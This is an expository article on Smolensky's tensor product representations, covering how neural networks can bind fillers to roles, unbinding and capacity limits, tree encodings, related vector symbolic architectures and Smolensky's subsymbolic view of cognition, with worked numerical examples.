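# Tensor product representations and the recovery of symbolic structure from trained neural networks

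## How can a vector record who did what to whom?

A tensor product representation is a method for encoding a structured object, such as a sentence, a list or a formula, as a single list of numbers. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed it in 1987 to show how a neural network could hold the kind of structure linguists and logicians describe with symbols. Developers do not build it into today's large language models, but since 2019 researchers have checked whether trained networks arrive at something like it on their own, first in small recurrent networks and by 2026 in large language models. They report good but imperfect fits, and people can reasonably disagree about what we can conclude from these about the inside of a network.

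### Vectors and symbol structures

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit has an activation, a number that depends on the activations of the units that feed into it. Training sets the weights, while the activations change with each input. The activations of one group of units at one moment, listed in a fixed order, form an activation vector, which has thousands of entries in a large model. The network processes sentences entirely by computing with these vectors.

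A symbolic structure, by contrast, has discrete elements in a definite arrangement, such as the letters Q, M, Z in a list, or P and Q in the formula "If P, then Q". Linguists usually draw a sentence as a tree. "Cats chase dogs" divides into a subject, "cats", and a predicate, "chase dogs", and the predicate divides again into a verb and an object. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) traces descriptions like this back to Pāṇini's account of language around 500 BCE and Aristotle's logic around 350 BCE. It also prints a sentence's tree beside a vector for the same sentence, and nothing in the two pictures matches. Yet networks that compute with such vectors now excel at language, mathematics and programming, areas that scholars long treated as symbolic.

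Sometimes the numbers in a vector are easy to interpret. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gives the example of NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce written English. Each of its output units stands for one phonetic feature of a speech sound. For the vowel in "we", the units for "front", "tensed" and "high-frequency" have the value 1, and those for "back", "stop" and "nasal" have the value 0. Smolensky calls this a distributed representation because each sound is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many sounds. NETtalk's input representation is local. It has seven pools of units, one for each of seven neighbouring letters, and each pool has a separate unit for every letter of the alphabet.

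### The binding problem

The simplest way to encode a sentence is to give each word a vector and add the vectors. Suppose "cats" is [1, 3], "chase" is [0, 2] and "dogs" is [4, 1]. The sum is [5, 6] for both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", because the order of addition doesn't affect the result. A later stage of the network that receives only [5, 6] cannot determine which animal is chasing the other.

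Recording who did what to whom is one case of the binding problem, the question of how a network can tie each piece of information to the place where it belongs. The name comes from cognitive science, where the network is usually the brain. McCoy and colleagues list cases outside language: 4−7 differs from 7−4, "If P, then Q" differs from "If Q, then P", and a program that joins text x to text y gives a different result from one that joins y to x.

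Much current research on the internals of neural networks assumes that a vector is a sum of vectors for separate concepts. This assumption, called the Linear Representation Hypothesis, has worked well. In one analysis that McCoy and colleagues cite, researchers found a component for the Golden Gate Bridge inside a network, and when they strengthened it, the network's output kept returning to the bridge. A sum is enough to record whether the bridge is present, but it fails when the arrangement of concepts matters.

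One solution is to give every pairing of a word with a position a separate, unrelated vector, so that cats-as-subject has one vector and cats-as-object has another. The sum then distinguishes the two sentences. But 50,000 words and 20 positions would require a million vectors, and nothing the network learned about cats as subjects would carry over to cats as objects. McCoy and colleagues think language models are unlikely to work this way, partly because they would have to learn such a large vocabulary.

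NETtalk's input avoids the problem by giving each letter position its own pool of units, which an engineer would call a register. Smolensky grants that the great majority of networks at the time handled structured data this way, but he considers registers neither natural nor desirable in a neural network. They make the positions local even where the contents are distributed, and he attributes much of the power of networks to distributed representation. He wanted a scheme in which every unit could help represent every element of the structure without mixing the elements up.

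### Fillers and roles

Smolensky's remedy begins by describing the structure in two lists instead of one. The fillers are the elements: "cats", "chase", "dogs". The roles are the positions that they occupy: subject, verb, object. A sentence is then a set of pairs, or bindings, each of which joins one filler to one role:

- "cats chase dogs": cats with subject, chase with verb, dogs with object
- "dogs chase cats": dogs with subject, chase with verb, cats with object

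The two sentences have the same fillers and the same roles and differ only in how these are paired. Fractions can be described the same way. In 3/7, the fillers 3 and 7 have the roles of numerator and denominator. Lists can too, but their roles have to be chosen. In the list Q, M, Z, the letter Z is both third from the left and first from the right, and we can't tell from the list alone which description a given network follows.

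Representing a filler in a role requires an operation that combines the filler vector with the role vector so that the result depends on both. In Smolensky's scheme, this operation is the tensor product, a kind of multiplication. A network with 50,000 fillers and 20 roles then has to learn 50,020 vectors instead of a million, because the operation supplies the combinations.

In 1990, Smolensky addressed the objection that theorists need not work out how a vector can record who did what to whom, because networks can learn their own representations. He doubted that the learning methods of the time were strong enough to find representations of linguistic structure, a doubt that later progress has made outdated. His other argument has held up better. Even if a network learns to represent sentences, he argued, someone still has to explain how it does so, and observing networks had explained very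 little, even for tasks much easier than language.

### Where the vectors are

Which vector a researcher should look at depends on the type of network.

The easiest case is a network in which an encoder turns the input into a single vector and a decoder produces the output from that vector. McCoy and colleagues use a network of this type that reverses lists of letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. They trained ten copies, and all ten reversed every list in a test set not used in training. The decoder receives only the encoder's vector, so that vector must contain both the identity of the letters and their order, which means the network has somehow solved the binding problem.

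Both halves of this network are recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time. At each step, a recurrent network computes a new vector, called the hidden state, from the previous hidden state and the next element. After the last letter, only the hidden state carries information about the list, so it is the natural place to look for structure.

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, keeps one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) instead of a single summary. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets the vector at one token take in information from the vectors at others, and a second operation then transforms each vector separately. Each layer computes a change to each vector and adds it. The running total at a token is called the residual stream. After the tenth layer,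 it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the first ten layers added.

A language model is a network trained to predict the next token of a text. Transformer language models receive information about the order of the tokens, but a word's position does not determine its role in the sentence. In "it is dogs that cats chase", the dogs come first but are the ones being chased. A model that handles the sentence correctly has to infer the roles, and the result may be in the residual stream at any of several tokens and layers. Researchers therefore have to choose where to look, which they do not have to do with the list-reversing network.

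### What it means to take a system apart

Asking whether a vector contains bindings means asking whether it can be separated into parts. Philosophers and systems theorists have asked the same question about other complex systems, and their terms are useful here.

Much of this starts with Simon (1962), *The Architecture of Complexity*. Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of artificial intelligence, describes a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. The cubicles start at very different temperatures. After some hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After some days, the whole building is at one temperature. Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable because the interactions between its parts are much weaker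 than the interactions within them. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on them only in an aggregate way, so once the temperatures within each room have evened out, one temperature reading per room is enough to describe the building well.

Simon also states the idea as a condition on a table of numbers. The entry r<sub>ij</sub> is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference. It is large if the two cubicles share a partition, small if a room wall separates them, and zero if they do not touch. If the cubicles are listed room by room, every large entry falls inside a square block along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is below some small number ε. Simon adds that the number of systems that satisfy the condition depends on how good an approximation we insist on. Near-decomposability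 is therefore a matter of degree, and applying the condition requires choosing ε.

He expected the property to be common in nature and gave an argument from evolution. Two watchmakers each build watches of 1,000 parts. One assembles them from stable groups of ten. The other builds each watch in a single run, and the unfinished watch falls apart whenever the telephone rings. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, the second watchmaker needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. Complex things that exist should therefore tend to consist of stable sub-units. In *Discovering Complexity*, a study of how biologists explain complex systems, Bechtel and Richardson (1993) report a reply by Richard Levins and William Wimsatt that parts that have come together can go on to specialize and adapt to one another, which makes the system less decomposable over time. The argument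 therefore helps explain how complex systems get started, but is rather little help in predicting how they end up.

The usual way to find out whether a system can be divided into parts is to assume that it can and see how well the assumption holds. Bechtel and Richardson describe two steps. Decomposition divides the system's overall activity into smaller tasks, and localization matches each task with a component that performs it. The component need not occupy one place, since its activity may extend over the whole system. This matters for vectors in which every number may contribute to every binding. Researchers can judge whether the assumption was realistic only afterwards, by how closely the resulting model approximates the system's behaviour. Even a close match can mislead. In 1842 the chemist Justus Liebig worked out a complete account of animal nutrition from the composition of food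 and waste, assuming that animals only break substances down. His account agreed with his data, but Claude Bernard later showed that animals also build up substances they need.

Research of this kind can end in any of three places.

**Simple localization** assigns the whole activity to one component. For example, it attributes a smoke alarm's noise entirely to the buzzer. Paul Broca made a claim of this type in 1861 when he attributed articulate speech to one area of the frontal cortex. Ylikoski observes in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization* that such an account identifies what produces the effect but doesn't explain how.

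**Complex localization** divides the activity among several components that pass their results along. A coffee machine, for example, has a grinder, a heater, a pump and a filter. The parts interact and their arrangement matters, but each has a job that makes sense in isolation, so a mechanic can remove any of them, test it and learn what it contributes. Carl Wernicke's 1874 account of language had this form, assigning different language tasks to different areas of the brain. Bechtel and Richardson equate systems whose parts work this way with Simon's nearly decomposable systems.

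In an **integrated system**, the organization of the whole helps determine what each part does. Two people carrying a sofa down a staircase correct each other at every step, so a film of only one of them would show lurches and pauses with no evident purpose. Bechtel and Richardson give the example of the mitochondrion, which was once an independent organism, but whose workings we can no longer understand apart from the cell around it.

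The strength of this last notion, integration, varies between texts. In Bechtel and Richardson's book, integration comes in degrees, and at the extreme the parts have no separate functions. *Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel, 1997) uses a weaker notion, in which the parts of an integrated system still carry out specific tasks but interact heavily. Bechtel cites a model of the macaque's visual system with 32 brain regions and roughly 300 sets of connections, in which different regions still deal with colour, shape and movement. On that reading, a system could be integrated and still be decomposed fairly well. Integration contrasts sharply with near-decomposability only in the strong sense, where behaviour depends so much on organization that nobody can assign separate functions to the parts.

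Bechtel and Richardson describe the opposite extreme, an "aggregative" system, in which rearranging the parts leaves the whole unchanged. The plain sum of word vectors is aggregative, so it is the same whether the cats chase the dogs or the dogs chase the cats. A vector that distinguishes the two must reflect how the words are organized. Each binding might make a separate contribution, so that "cats as subject" adds the same numbers to the vector whether the cats chase dogs or ignore mice. An experimenter could then subtract that contribution and add the one for "dogs as subject" in its place. Or the contribution of "cats" might change with every other word in the sentence, leaving no separate piece to remove. When a network handles structured input, do its vectors have separable symbolic parts?

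## How does a tensor product representation work?

A tensor product representation is built so that its parts can be separated. A given binding adds the same numbers whatever else the structure contains, and a simple calculation recovers the fillers. The method uses ordinary linear algebra and can be shown with lists of two letters.

### Building the representation

The construction starts with a choice of fillers and roles, which Smolensky calls a role decomposition. For lists, the obvious roles are positions. The list ABA consists of A in first position, B in second and A in third. These bindings form an unordered set, since the roles record the order.

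Roles can also be neighbourhoods instead of positions, so that the B in ABA has the role "between A and A". David Rumelhart and James McClelland used such roles in a network that learned English past tenses. They suit this task because the past-tense ending depends on the sound before it ("buzzed" ends in a d sound and "bussed" in a t sound). But neighbourhoods can't distinguish AAA from AAAA, because both lists contain an A at the start followed by an A, an A between two As, and an A at the end preceded by an A. Smolensky calls a decomposition faithful if different structures always have different sets of bindings. Positions are faithful for single lists, but not when a network has to hold two lists at once, because AB and CD together have the same bindings as AD and CB together. Roles such as "comes before B" distinguish these pairs.

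Next, every filler and every role gets a vector. Suppose the letter A has the filler vector a = [1, 2] and B has b = [3, 1], while the first position has the role vector r<sub>1</sub> = [1, 0] and the second has r<sub>2</sub> = [1, 1]. These numbers are arbitrary.

The tensor product of a filler vector f and a role vector r, written f ⊗ r, is the table of all products of an entry of f with an entry of r. For two vectors, it is the same thing as the outer product of matrix algebra. If f has n entries and r has m, the table has n × m. Its rows correspond to the entries of the filler and its columns to the entries of the role. With semicolons between rows, the binding of B to second position is

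b ⊗ r<sub>2</sub> = [3×1, 3×1; 1×1, 1×1] = [3, 3; 1, 1].

The representation of the whole list is the sum of its bindings, entry by entry:

| List | Binding in first position | Binding in second position | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | [1, 0; 2, 0] | [3, 3; 1, 1] | [4, 3; 3, 1] |
| BA | [3, 0; 1, 0] | [1, 1; 2, 2] | [4, 1; 3, 2] |

The two lists now have different representations, although the filler vectors of each sum to [4, 3]. In general, a structure with fillers f<sub>i</sub> in roles r<sub>i</sub> has the representation T = Σ f<sub>i</sub> ⊗ r<sub>i</sub>.

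If each entry of the filler and role vectors stands for a feature, each entry of the matrix stands for a conjunction of a filler feature and a role feature. For example, if one filler entry stands for "is a vowel" and one role entry for "is near the start", the matrix entry for that pair represents a vowel near the start of the list. Smolensky calls the unit that holds such an entry a binding unit.

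Because the bindings add up, changing one of them has the same effect in every context. Replacing A with B in first position adds (b − a) ⊗ r<sub>1</sub> = [2, 0; −1, 0] to the matrix, whichever letter comes second. This regularity limits what a later linear stage of the network can compute, as Smolensky shows with the four strings AX, BX, AY and BY. The vector for BY must equal the vector for BX plus the vector for AY minus the vector for AX, so a linear stage that gives 0 for AX and 1 for both BX and AY must give 2 for BY. Storing an arbitrary response to each of the four strings therefore requires a nonlinear step, or a code in which the bindings are not independent.

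### Recovering the fillers

Unbinding means multiplying the matrix by a vector u chosen for the role in question. Since the matrix is a sum of bindings, the result is a weighted sum of fillers:

T u = Σ f<sub>i</sub> (r<sub>i</sub> · u).

The dot stands for the inner product, the sum of the products of corresponding entries. To recover the first letter alone, u must have an inner product of 1 with r<sub>1</sub> and 0 with r<sub>2</sub>. The vector u<sub>1</sub> = [1, −1] meets both conditions. For second position, the conditions are reversed, and u<sub>2</sub> = [0, 1] meets them. Applied to the matrix for AB, these unbinding vectors give

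- [4, 3; 3, 1] times u<sub>1</sub> = [4 − 3, 3 − 1] = [1, 2], which is a
- [4, 3; 3, 1] times u<sub>2</sub> = [3, 1], which is b

The same two vectors recover b and then a from the matrix for BA. These vectors don't depend on the letters, so they would work for any fillers.

A shortcut is to multiply by the role vector itself, which Smolensky calls self-addressing unbinding. This returns the right filler, up to a scale factor, if the role vectors are at right angles. Otherwise the other fillers contribute to the result, which he calls intrusion. In the example, multiplying either matrix by r<sub>1</sub> returns [4, 3], the sum of the fillers, because r<sub>1</sub> has an inner product of 1 with both itself and r<sub>2</sub>. The intrusion of role j into role i, relative to the correct filler, is the cosine of the angle between the two role vectors times the length of role j's vector divided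 by the length of role i's. The angle between r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> is 45 degrees and r<sub>2</sub> is √2 times as long as r<sub>1</sub>, so the intrusion of r<sub>2</sub> into r<sub>1</sub> is 1.

Unbinding also works in the other direction, from a letter to its position. The vector [−1/5, 3/5] has an inner product of 1 with a and 0 with b. Multiplying the rows of the matrix for AB by this vector gives [1, 0], the vector for first position. If A occurs twice, as in ABA, the result is the sum of the role vectors for its two positions.

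When can exact unbinding fail? Add a third position to the example, with the role vector r<sub>3</sub> = [2, 1], which happens to equal r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub>. Its unbinding vector would need an inner product of 1 with r<sub>3</sub> and 0 with each of the others. But its inner product with r<sub>3</sub> is the sum of its inner products with r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub>, which is 0, so no such vector exists. A cleverer method would not help either. For any filler c,

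c ⊗ r<sub>3</sub> = c ⊗ r<sub>1</sub> + c ⊗ r<sub>2</sub>,

so a lone C in third position has the same matrix as C in both first and second position. The general requirement is that the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Vectors with m entries allow at most m independent roles.

Smolensky's theorem has a slightly weaker requirement, because only the roles that a structure fills must be independent. A list with letters in first and third position but nothing in second can still be unbound exactly. The unbinding vector for first position is then [1, −2] instead of [1, −1], so unbinding requires knowing in advance which positions are filled.

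Smolensky describes how a network could carry out these operations. Its connections would multiply the activities of a filler unit and a role unit and pass the product to a binding unit. He also notes that the resulting matrix is identical to the weights of a simple associative memory. The Hebb rule, a classic learning rule, strengthens the connection between two units in proportion to the product of their activities. If a network uses this rule to associate each role with its filler, the weights it learns are the tensor product representation, and recall is self-addressing unbinding. These constructions show that networks can bind in this way, but a network may arrive at a tensor product representation by quite different steps. McCoy and colleagues point out that the networks they study usually have no tensor product among their operations.

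### Registers as a special case

In *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* (1987), Smolensky observed that the usual methods of storing lists in networks were already trivial tensor products. These methods differ in how their filler and role vectors use the units.

In a **purely local** representation, every filler vector and every role vector has a single 1 and is otherwise 0. With a = [1, 0], b = [0, 1], r<sub>1</sub> = [1, 0] and r<sub>2</sub> = [0, 1], the list AB is [1, 0; 0, 1] and BA is [0, 1; 1, 0]. Each unit is reserved for one letter in one position, as in NETtalk's input. The number of units is therefore the number of letters times the number of positions, and most are inactive at any moment. The vectors for similar letters have nothing in common, so a network can't apply what it learns about one letter to another.

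In a **semi-local** representation, the fillers are distributed but the roles are still local. With the original a = [1, 2] and b = [3, 1], AB becomes [1, 3; 2, 1]. Each column is a register holding a copy of one filler. McClelland and Rumelhart's model of how people read four-letter words had such registers, with each letter represented as a pattern of line segments. Letters with similar shapes had similar patterns, but only when they occupied the same position. The model had no register for a fifth letter.

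In a **fully distributed** representation, the filler and role vectors are both patterns over several units, as in the worked example, where the first column of the matrix mixes both letters. Unlike registers, this scheme allows similar roles to have similar vectors. Smolensky illustrates it with a recording of speech in which each role is a moment in time, represented by a bump of activity over a row of five units. Neighbouring moments have overlapping bumps, so what a network learns about one moment partly applies to the next.

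As long as the role vectors are independent, a distributed tensor product is a set of registers in a different coordinate system. For example, multiplying the register matrix [1, 3; 2, 1] by the matrix whose rows are r<sub>1</sub> = [1, 0] and r<sub>2</sub> = [1, 1] gives [4, 3; 3, 1], the distributed representation of the same list. Smolensky finds that a network with purely linear units would therefore behave the same way with either representation, with some qualifications about capacity, damage and learning. Destroying one unit, for instance, erases part of one letter in a register but slightly degrades every letter in a distributed code. The equivalence does not hold in networks with nonlinear units, which include every network of practical interest.

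### When the roles outnumber the dimensions

Registers also fill up abruptly. Ten registers can hold ten items perfectly but cannot hold an eleventh. In a distributed tensor product representation, a network can add an eleventh binding even if its role vectors have only ten entries. It can then no longer unbind all eleven exactly, and every recovered filler contains some crosstalk, the combined interference from all the others. Crosstalk gets worse as bindings are added, but the representation never stops responding to new items. Smolensky calls this graceful saturation.

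Crosstalk limits how many bindings fit. Smolensky calculated it for role vectors of length 1 that point in random directions. In a space with many dimensions, two such vectors are usually nearly at right angles. With N dimensions, the average size of the crosstalk between two roles is about √(2/(π(N − 1))), which is 0.08 for N = 100. The sum of these averages reaches the size of the correct filler at about 13 bindings for N = 100 and about 126 for N = 10,000, so a hundred times as many dimensions allow only about ten times as many bindings.

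He considered this estimate very conservative because it assumes that all the errors point in the same direction, when many of them cancel. Haley and Smolensky (2020), in *Invertible Tree Embeddings using a Cryptographic Role Embedding Scheme*, measured how much this matters. They drew random fillers and roles, added up the bindings, unbound each role with its own vector, and chose the filler in the vocabulary closest to the noisy result. They tried role vectors with 25, 100 and 200 entries and vocabularies of 2,000 to 50,000 fillers. The closest filler was generally wrong less than 1% of the time as long as there were fewer than about two bindings per role dimension, which means that 100 dimensions can hold about 200 bindings instead of 13.

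The gap has two causes. First, random errors accumulate with the square root of their number, so k bindings in n dimensions produce crosstalk about √(k/n) times the size of the correct filler. At two bindings per dimension, the crosstalk is still about 1.4 times the size of the filler. Second, choosing the closest item in a known vocabulary is much easier than recovering an exact vector, because the crosstalk is a mixture of many fillers and doesn't closely resemble any of them, while the correct filler is always present at full strength.

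Real sentences are a harder test, because words that occur together tend to have similar vectors and common words repeat. Haley and Smolensky encoded 49,442 sentences from a Reuters news corpus, using standard word vectors with 300 entries, a vocabulary of about three million words, and random position vectors with 25 entries. The limit was again about two words for each entry in the position vectors.

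Cancellation can fail, though. In the worst case they consider, one role holds one filler and all the other roles hold the same second filler, so that every intrusion points the same way. For a large number of bindings k, they derive an upper limit on the probability of returning the wrong one of the two:

e<sup>−n/2k</sup> / √(2πn/k).

The upper limit on the error rate is 24% when there are as many bindings as dimensions, and less than 0.1% when there are ten dimensions per binding. The error rates in their simulations were well below the limit. How much a given number of dimensions can hold therefore depends on how repetitive the structures are, as well as on how many items they contain.

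### Trees, and how fast they grow

A list needs one role per position. In a tree, the positions are nested: "dogs" in "cats chase dogs" is the right branch of the right branch. The role vector for that position can itself be a tensor product, r<sub>right</sub> ⊗ r<sub>right</sub>. The phrase "chase dogs" is a small tensor product representation,

chase ⊗ r<sub>left</sub> + dogs ⊗ r<sub>right</sub>,

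and the whole phrase then serves as the filler of r<sub>right</sub> in the sentence. For this use of a representation as a filler in a larger one, Haley and Smolensky cite Legendre, Miyata and Smolensky, in *Distributed Recursive Structure Processing*.

The same unbinding operation works at every level. Unbinding "right" from the sentence gives the representation of "chase dogs" with both words in place, and unbinding "right" from that gives "dogs". Smolensky proves that the basic tree operations of the programming language Lisp each correspond to one linear transformation. These operations take the left or right part of a tree, however much it contains, or join two trees into a larger one. Smolensky presents the transformations as mathematical relations between vectors, which a network may or may not carry out as separate steps. A single unbinding with a filler vector also shows whether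 a given word occurs anywhere in the tree, whereas a conventional program has to search the branches one by one.

Each level of nesting multiplies the size of the representation by the number of role dimensions. With 100-dimensional fillers and 10-dimensional roles, a binding has 1,000 numbers at depth one, 10,000 at depth two, 100,000 at depth three and 100 million at depth six. Two role dimensions are enough to keep "left" and "right" independent, which reduces the size at depth three to 800 numbers, but the size still doubles with each further level. A tree with words at several depths also needs a separate array for each depth. Giving each tree position its own role vector instead of nesting roles doesn't prevent the growth in size, because the number of possible positions grows just as fast and exact unbinding needs a dimension for each.

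Most trees, however, are nearly empty. A twenty-word sentence fills a tiny fraction of the positions that a tree of its depth could have, and only filled positions cause crosstalk. Haley and Smolensky take advantage of this by giving up exact unbinding. They write the path from each position to the root as a string of bits and feed it to a cryptographic hash function, which always gives the same output for the same input but gives unrelated outputs for similar inputs. From the output they compute a vector of length 1 that is effectively random. They don't have to store the vector because they can recompute it from the path.

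They tested this on 35,379 parse trees of English sentences. Using role vectors with 200 entries and filler vectors with 150, which gives 200 × 150 = 30,000 numbers per tree, they reconstructed trees of fewer than 150 nodes with an error below 1%. (The error is one minus the F-score, which measures the overlap between the reconstructed and true nodes.) They calculate that an exact representation would need 8.6 × 10<sup>57</sup> numbers. This is partly because one unusual sentence has a node with 98 children, so the exact representation reserves 98 places under every node down to a depth of 29. Even a purely binary tree of that depth would need tens of billions of numbers.

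Trees held less than lists, between 0.69 and 1 filled nodes per role dimension instead of two. The reconstruction starts at the root and has to determine at each node whether the tree continues to the right or below. One wrong decision can cut off a whole subtree or add one that doesn't exist. When Haley and Smolensky supplied the correct decision at each node in a preliminary test, the limit appeared to rise to about two.

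### The linearly transformed version

Nobody should expect a trained network to contain a tensor product in the tidy form of the worked example. Its vectors come in whatever size the designer chose, and training has no reason to arrange their entries in the order of a multiplication table. McCoy and colleagues therefore look for a looser form, the linearly transformed TPR:

E = W(Σ f<sub>i</sub> ⊗ r<sub>i</sub>) + b.

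The sum of bindings is first flattened into one long vector, so that [4, 3; 3, 1] becomes [4, 3, 3, 1]. The matrix W then multiplies this vector, and b, a vector of constants unrelated to the letter B, is added to the result. Adding b makes the transformation affine, strictly speaking, but McCoy and colleagues call it linear.

McCoy and colleagues give two reasons for adding W and b. The first is that a plain tensor product may be the wrong size. If a network's vectors have 127 entries, a prime number, a tensor product would fit only if the filler vectors or the role vectors had a single entry. W can convert a product of any size into a vector of any other size. The second is that the network may use the same arrangement in different coordinates, with its entries shuffled, stretched or rotated. They compare this to measuring height in feet instead of metres, which changes the numbers but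 not what is being measured.

Since W acts on each binding separately, E equals b plus a sum of vectors W(f<sub>i</sub> ⊗ r<sub>i</sub>), one for each binding. "A in first position" therefore still contributes the same numbers in every list, which is the property that matters most for taking the vector apart. Whether the fillers can still be recovered depends on W. A later stage of the network can undo W if it only rotates or stretches, but the loss may be permanent if W discards dimensions. For example, a W that keeps only the first column of the matrix turns both [4, 3; 3, 1] and [4, 1; 3, 2] into [4, 3], so the order of the letters is lost.

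The formula's possible encodings range from the plain sum of word vectors to a separate, unrelated vector for every binding. If the filler vectors are linearly independent, and the role vectors are too, then so are their tensor products, and W can send each product to any vector. The formula constrains how fillers combine with roles only when the filler and role vectors have few dimensions compared with the number of fillers and roles, so that the bindings have to share structure. The success of a fit to a trained network therefore has to be judged with those dimensions in mind.

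### Other ways of binding with vectors

Several researchers have proposed alternatives that avoid the growth in size. They go by the name of vector symbolic architectures, and the best known are probably the holographic reduced representations that Tony Plate introduced in 1991. Plate binds a filler to a role by circular convolution, which takes two vectors of the same length and returns a third of that length. For vectors with two entries, the result is

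[f<sub>1</sub>r<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>r<sub>2</sub>, f<sub>1</sub>r<sub>2</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>r<sub>1</sub>],

where the subscripts now number the entries of one filler vector f and one role vector r. Each of these four products is already an entry of the tensor product f ⊗ r. Convolution just adds them up along diagonals, with the diagonals wrapping around at the edge of the matrix. For the list AB, it turns [4, 3; 3, 1] into [4 + 1, 3 + 3] = [5, 6]. For BA, it turns [4, 1; 3, 2] into [6, 4]. Adding up selected entries is a linear operation, so a matrix W of zeros and ones does the job, and a holographic reduced representation is a linearly transformed TPR.

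Ross Gayler's Multiply-Add-Permute scheme binds two vectors by multiplying their corresponding entries. This keeps only the main diagonal of the tensor product, giving [4, 1] for AB and [4, 2] for BA. Smolensky had already noticed the same pattern in a network by David Touretzky and Geoffrey Hinton, which represents triples of letters using only the diagonal entries of a three-way tensor product.

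McCoy and colleagues state that all major vector symbolic architectures are special cases in this sense. Haley and Smolensky make a similar claim about an overlapping group of methods, but note that some of them also squash each entry with a nonlinear function, which no choice of W can reproduce. Pentti Kanerva's binary spatter codes, for example, combine bindings by a majority vote on each bit, so the representation is a sum only before the vote.

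Nested structures need far fewer numbers with the shorter codes. Binding two vectors of 1,000 entries by convolution gives 1,000 numbers, compared with a million for the tensor product, and binding the result to a further role gives 1,000 again. However, the shorter codes don't allow exact unbinding. Two numbers can't determine two unknown fillers with two entries each, so a system that uses such a code has to clean up the result by comparing it with a list of known fillers, as Haley and Smolensky do.

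A researcher can search a trained network for linearly transformed TPRs without guessing which kind of binding it uses, because the search can succeed with any member of this family. But as McCoy and colleagues acknowledge, a successful fit doesn't reveal which member it has found. It supports only what all members have in common, that the network binds fillers to roles by multiplication and combines the bindings by addition.

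## What did Smolensky mean by saying that networks only approximate symbols?

Unbinding is exact when the role vectors are linearly independent. Yet Smolensky held that a neural network only approximates a symbol system. He made the case a year after he proposed the tensor product scheme, in a long article that the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed together with comments from other researchers. The argument of Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, is mostly about how networks compute, and has little to do with the algebra of bindings. (Connectionism is the attempt to explain the mind with neural networks.)

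### Three levels of description

Smolensky describes thinking systems at three levels. The neural level is that of cells and synapses. The conceptual level contains the ideas people consciously use, such as "voltage" or "past tense", and the rules that combine them. Between these lies the subsymbolic level, which consists of the activations of a network's units and the equations by which they change. (Strictly, he calls the level "subconceptual" and the approach "subsymbolic", but one word is enough for both.)

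At the subsymbolic level, a unit stands for something finer than a concept. Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network represents each word, such as "go" or "went", as a pattern over many units. A single unit might stand for a rounded sound that follows a front sound and precedes a back sound.

Smolensky argues that networks need such units because their operations are simple. A symbolic program can use symbols with simple meanings because it can do almost anything with them. A typical unit only adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a fixed function, so the complexity has to be in the representations. He thinks a network with one unit per concept might explain how quickly people name words, but not how they answer questions.

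He also denies that these networks are models of neurons. Like the cortex, the networks have continuously varying states and store knowledge in adjustable connections. But neurons have positions in space that affect how they connect, and they send discrete signals over long distances. The units of a typical network have neither property. He hopes that a good network model would be a simplified description of the brain.

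Smolensky's central claim is that a complete, formal and precise account of intuition is generally tractable only at the subsymbolic level. By intuition he means nearly all skilled performance, including perception, fluent speech and an expert's quick judgement. A conceptual account of these has to be incomplete, informal or imprecise. A symbolic description fits conscious rule-following well, because a novice working through memorized instructions holds each one in mind as a stable pattern of activity. With practice, the connections come to produce the answer directly, before the network can retrieve a rule, and the symbolic description fits less closely.

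A computer's levels of description match exactly, because the machine instructions compiled from a program carry out every step of it. A programmer can therefore predict the output without knowing anything about the hardware. Smolensky thinks symbols relate to networks more the way classical mechanics relates to quantum mechanics. Newton's laws work very well for billiard balls and fail for electrons, and quantum mechanics explains both facts. In the same way, he wants a theory of networks to explain when symbolic rules describe behaviour well, when they don't, and why.

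### A network that reasons about circuits

Smolensky's main example is a network he built with Mary Riley in 1984. It answers questions about one simple electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a certain resistance increases. One set of units, the feature units, represents whether each quantity goes up, goes down or stays the same. Each unit in a second set, the knowledge atoms, represents a small combination of changes that the laws of physics allow.

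Under Ohm's law, for example, voltage equals current times resistance. Each of these three quantities can rise, fall or stay the same, which gives 27 combinations, and the law allows 13 of them. If the current rises and the resistance stays the same, the voltage has to rise, but if the resistance falls instead, the voltage can rise, fall or stay the same. The network's knowledge of the law is spread over the atoms for the permitted combinations, with no unit for the law itself.

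The connections run in both directions. An active atom pushes the feature units towards its combination, and feature units that match that combination activate the atom. Smolensky calls each connection a soft constraint, because the other connections can outweigh it. The question fixes the values of some feature units. The remaining units change hundreds of times before the network settles on an answer.

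A quantity called harmony measures how well a state of the network satisfies all the constraints together. The units behave partly at random, and a parameter called the temperature, which falls towards zero during the computation, controls how much. In networks of this kind, once activity has reached equilibrium at temperature T, the probability of a state with harmony H is proportional to

e<sup>H/T</sup>.

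Suppose the right answer has a harmony of 2 and the best wrong answer has a harmony of 1. At T = 1, the right answer is e<sup>1</sup> ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the wrong one. At T = 0.1, it is e<sup>10</sup> ≈ 22,000 times as likely. The wrong answer becomes impossible only in the limit as T goes to zero, and the network stays near equilibrium only if T falls slowly enough.

This is why the mathematical guarantee for the network assumes unlimited time. With unlimited time and a well-posed problem, the network always finds the right answer, as if it had the laws of circuits stored inside it. Its intermediate steps also look symbolic. Many small changes in the units add up to a commitment to one part of the answer, and the network makes these commitments in essentially the same order as a conventional rule-based program.

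Under other conditions, the resemblance breaks down:

- With less time, the network is more likely to settle on a wrong answer.
- With too little information, it settles on one of the several answers that fit.
- With contradictory information, it satisfies as many of the laws as it can.

Smolensky writes that "the system can violate Ohm's Law if it has to." A rule-based program, by contrast, might deduce nothing if it has too little information, and could deduce any conclusion if its information is contradictory.

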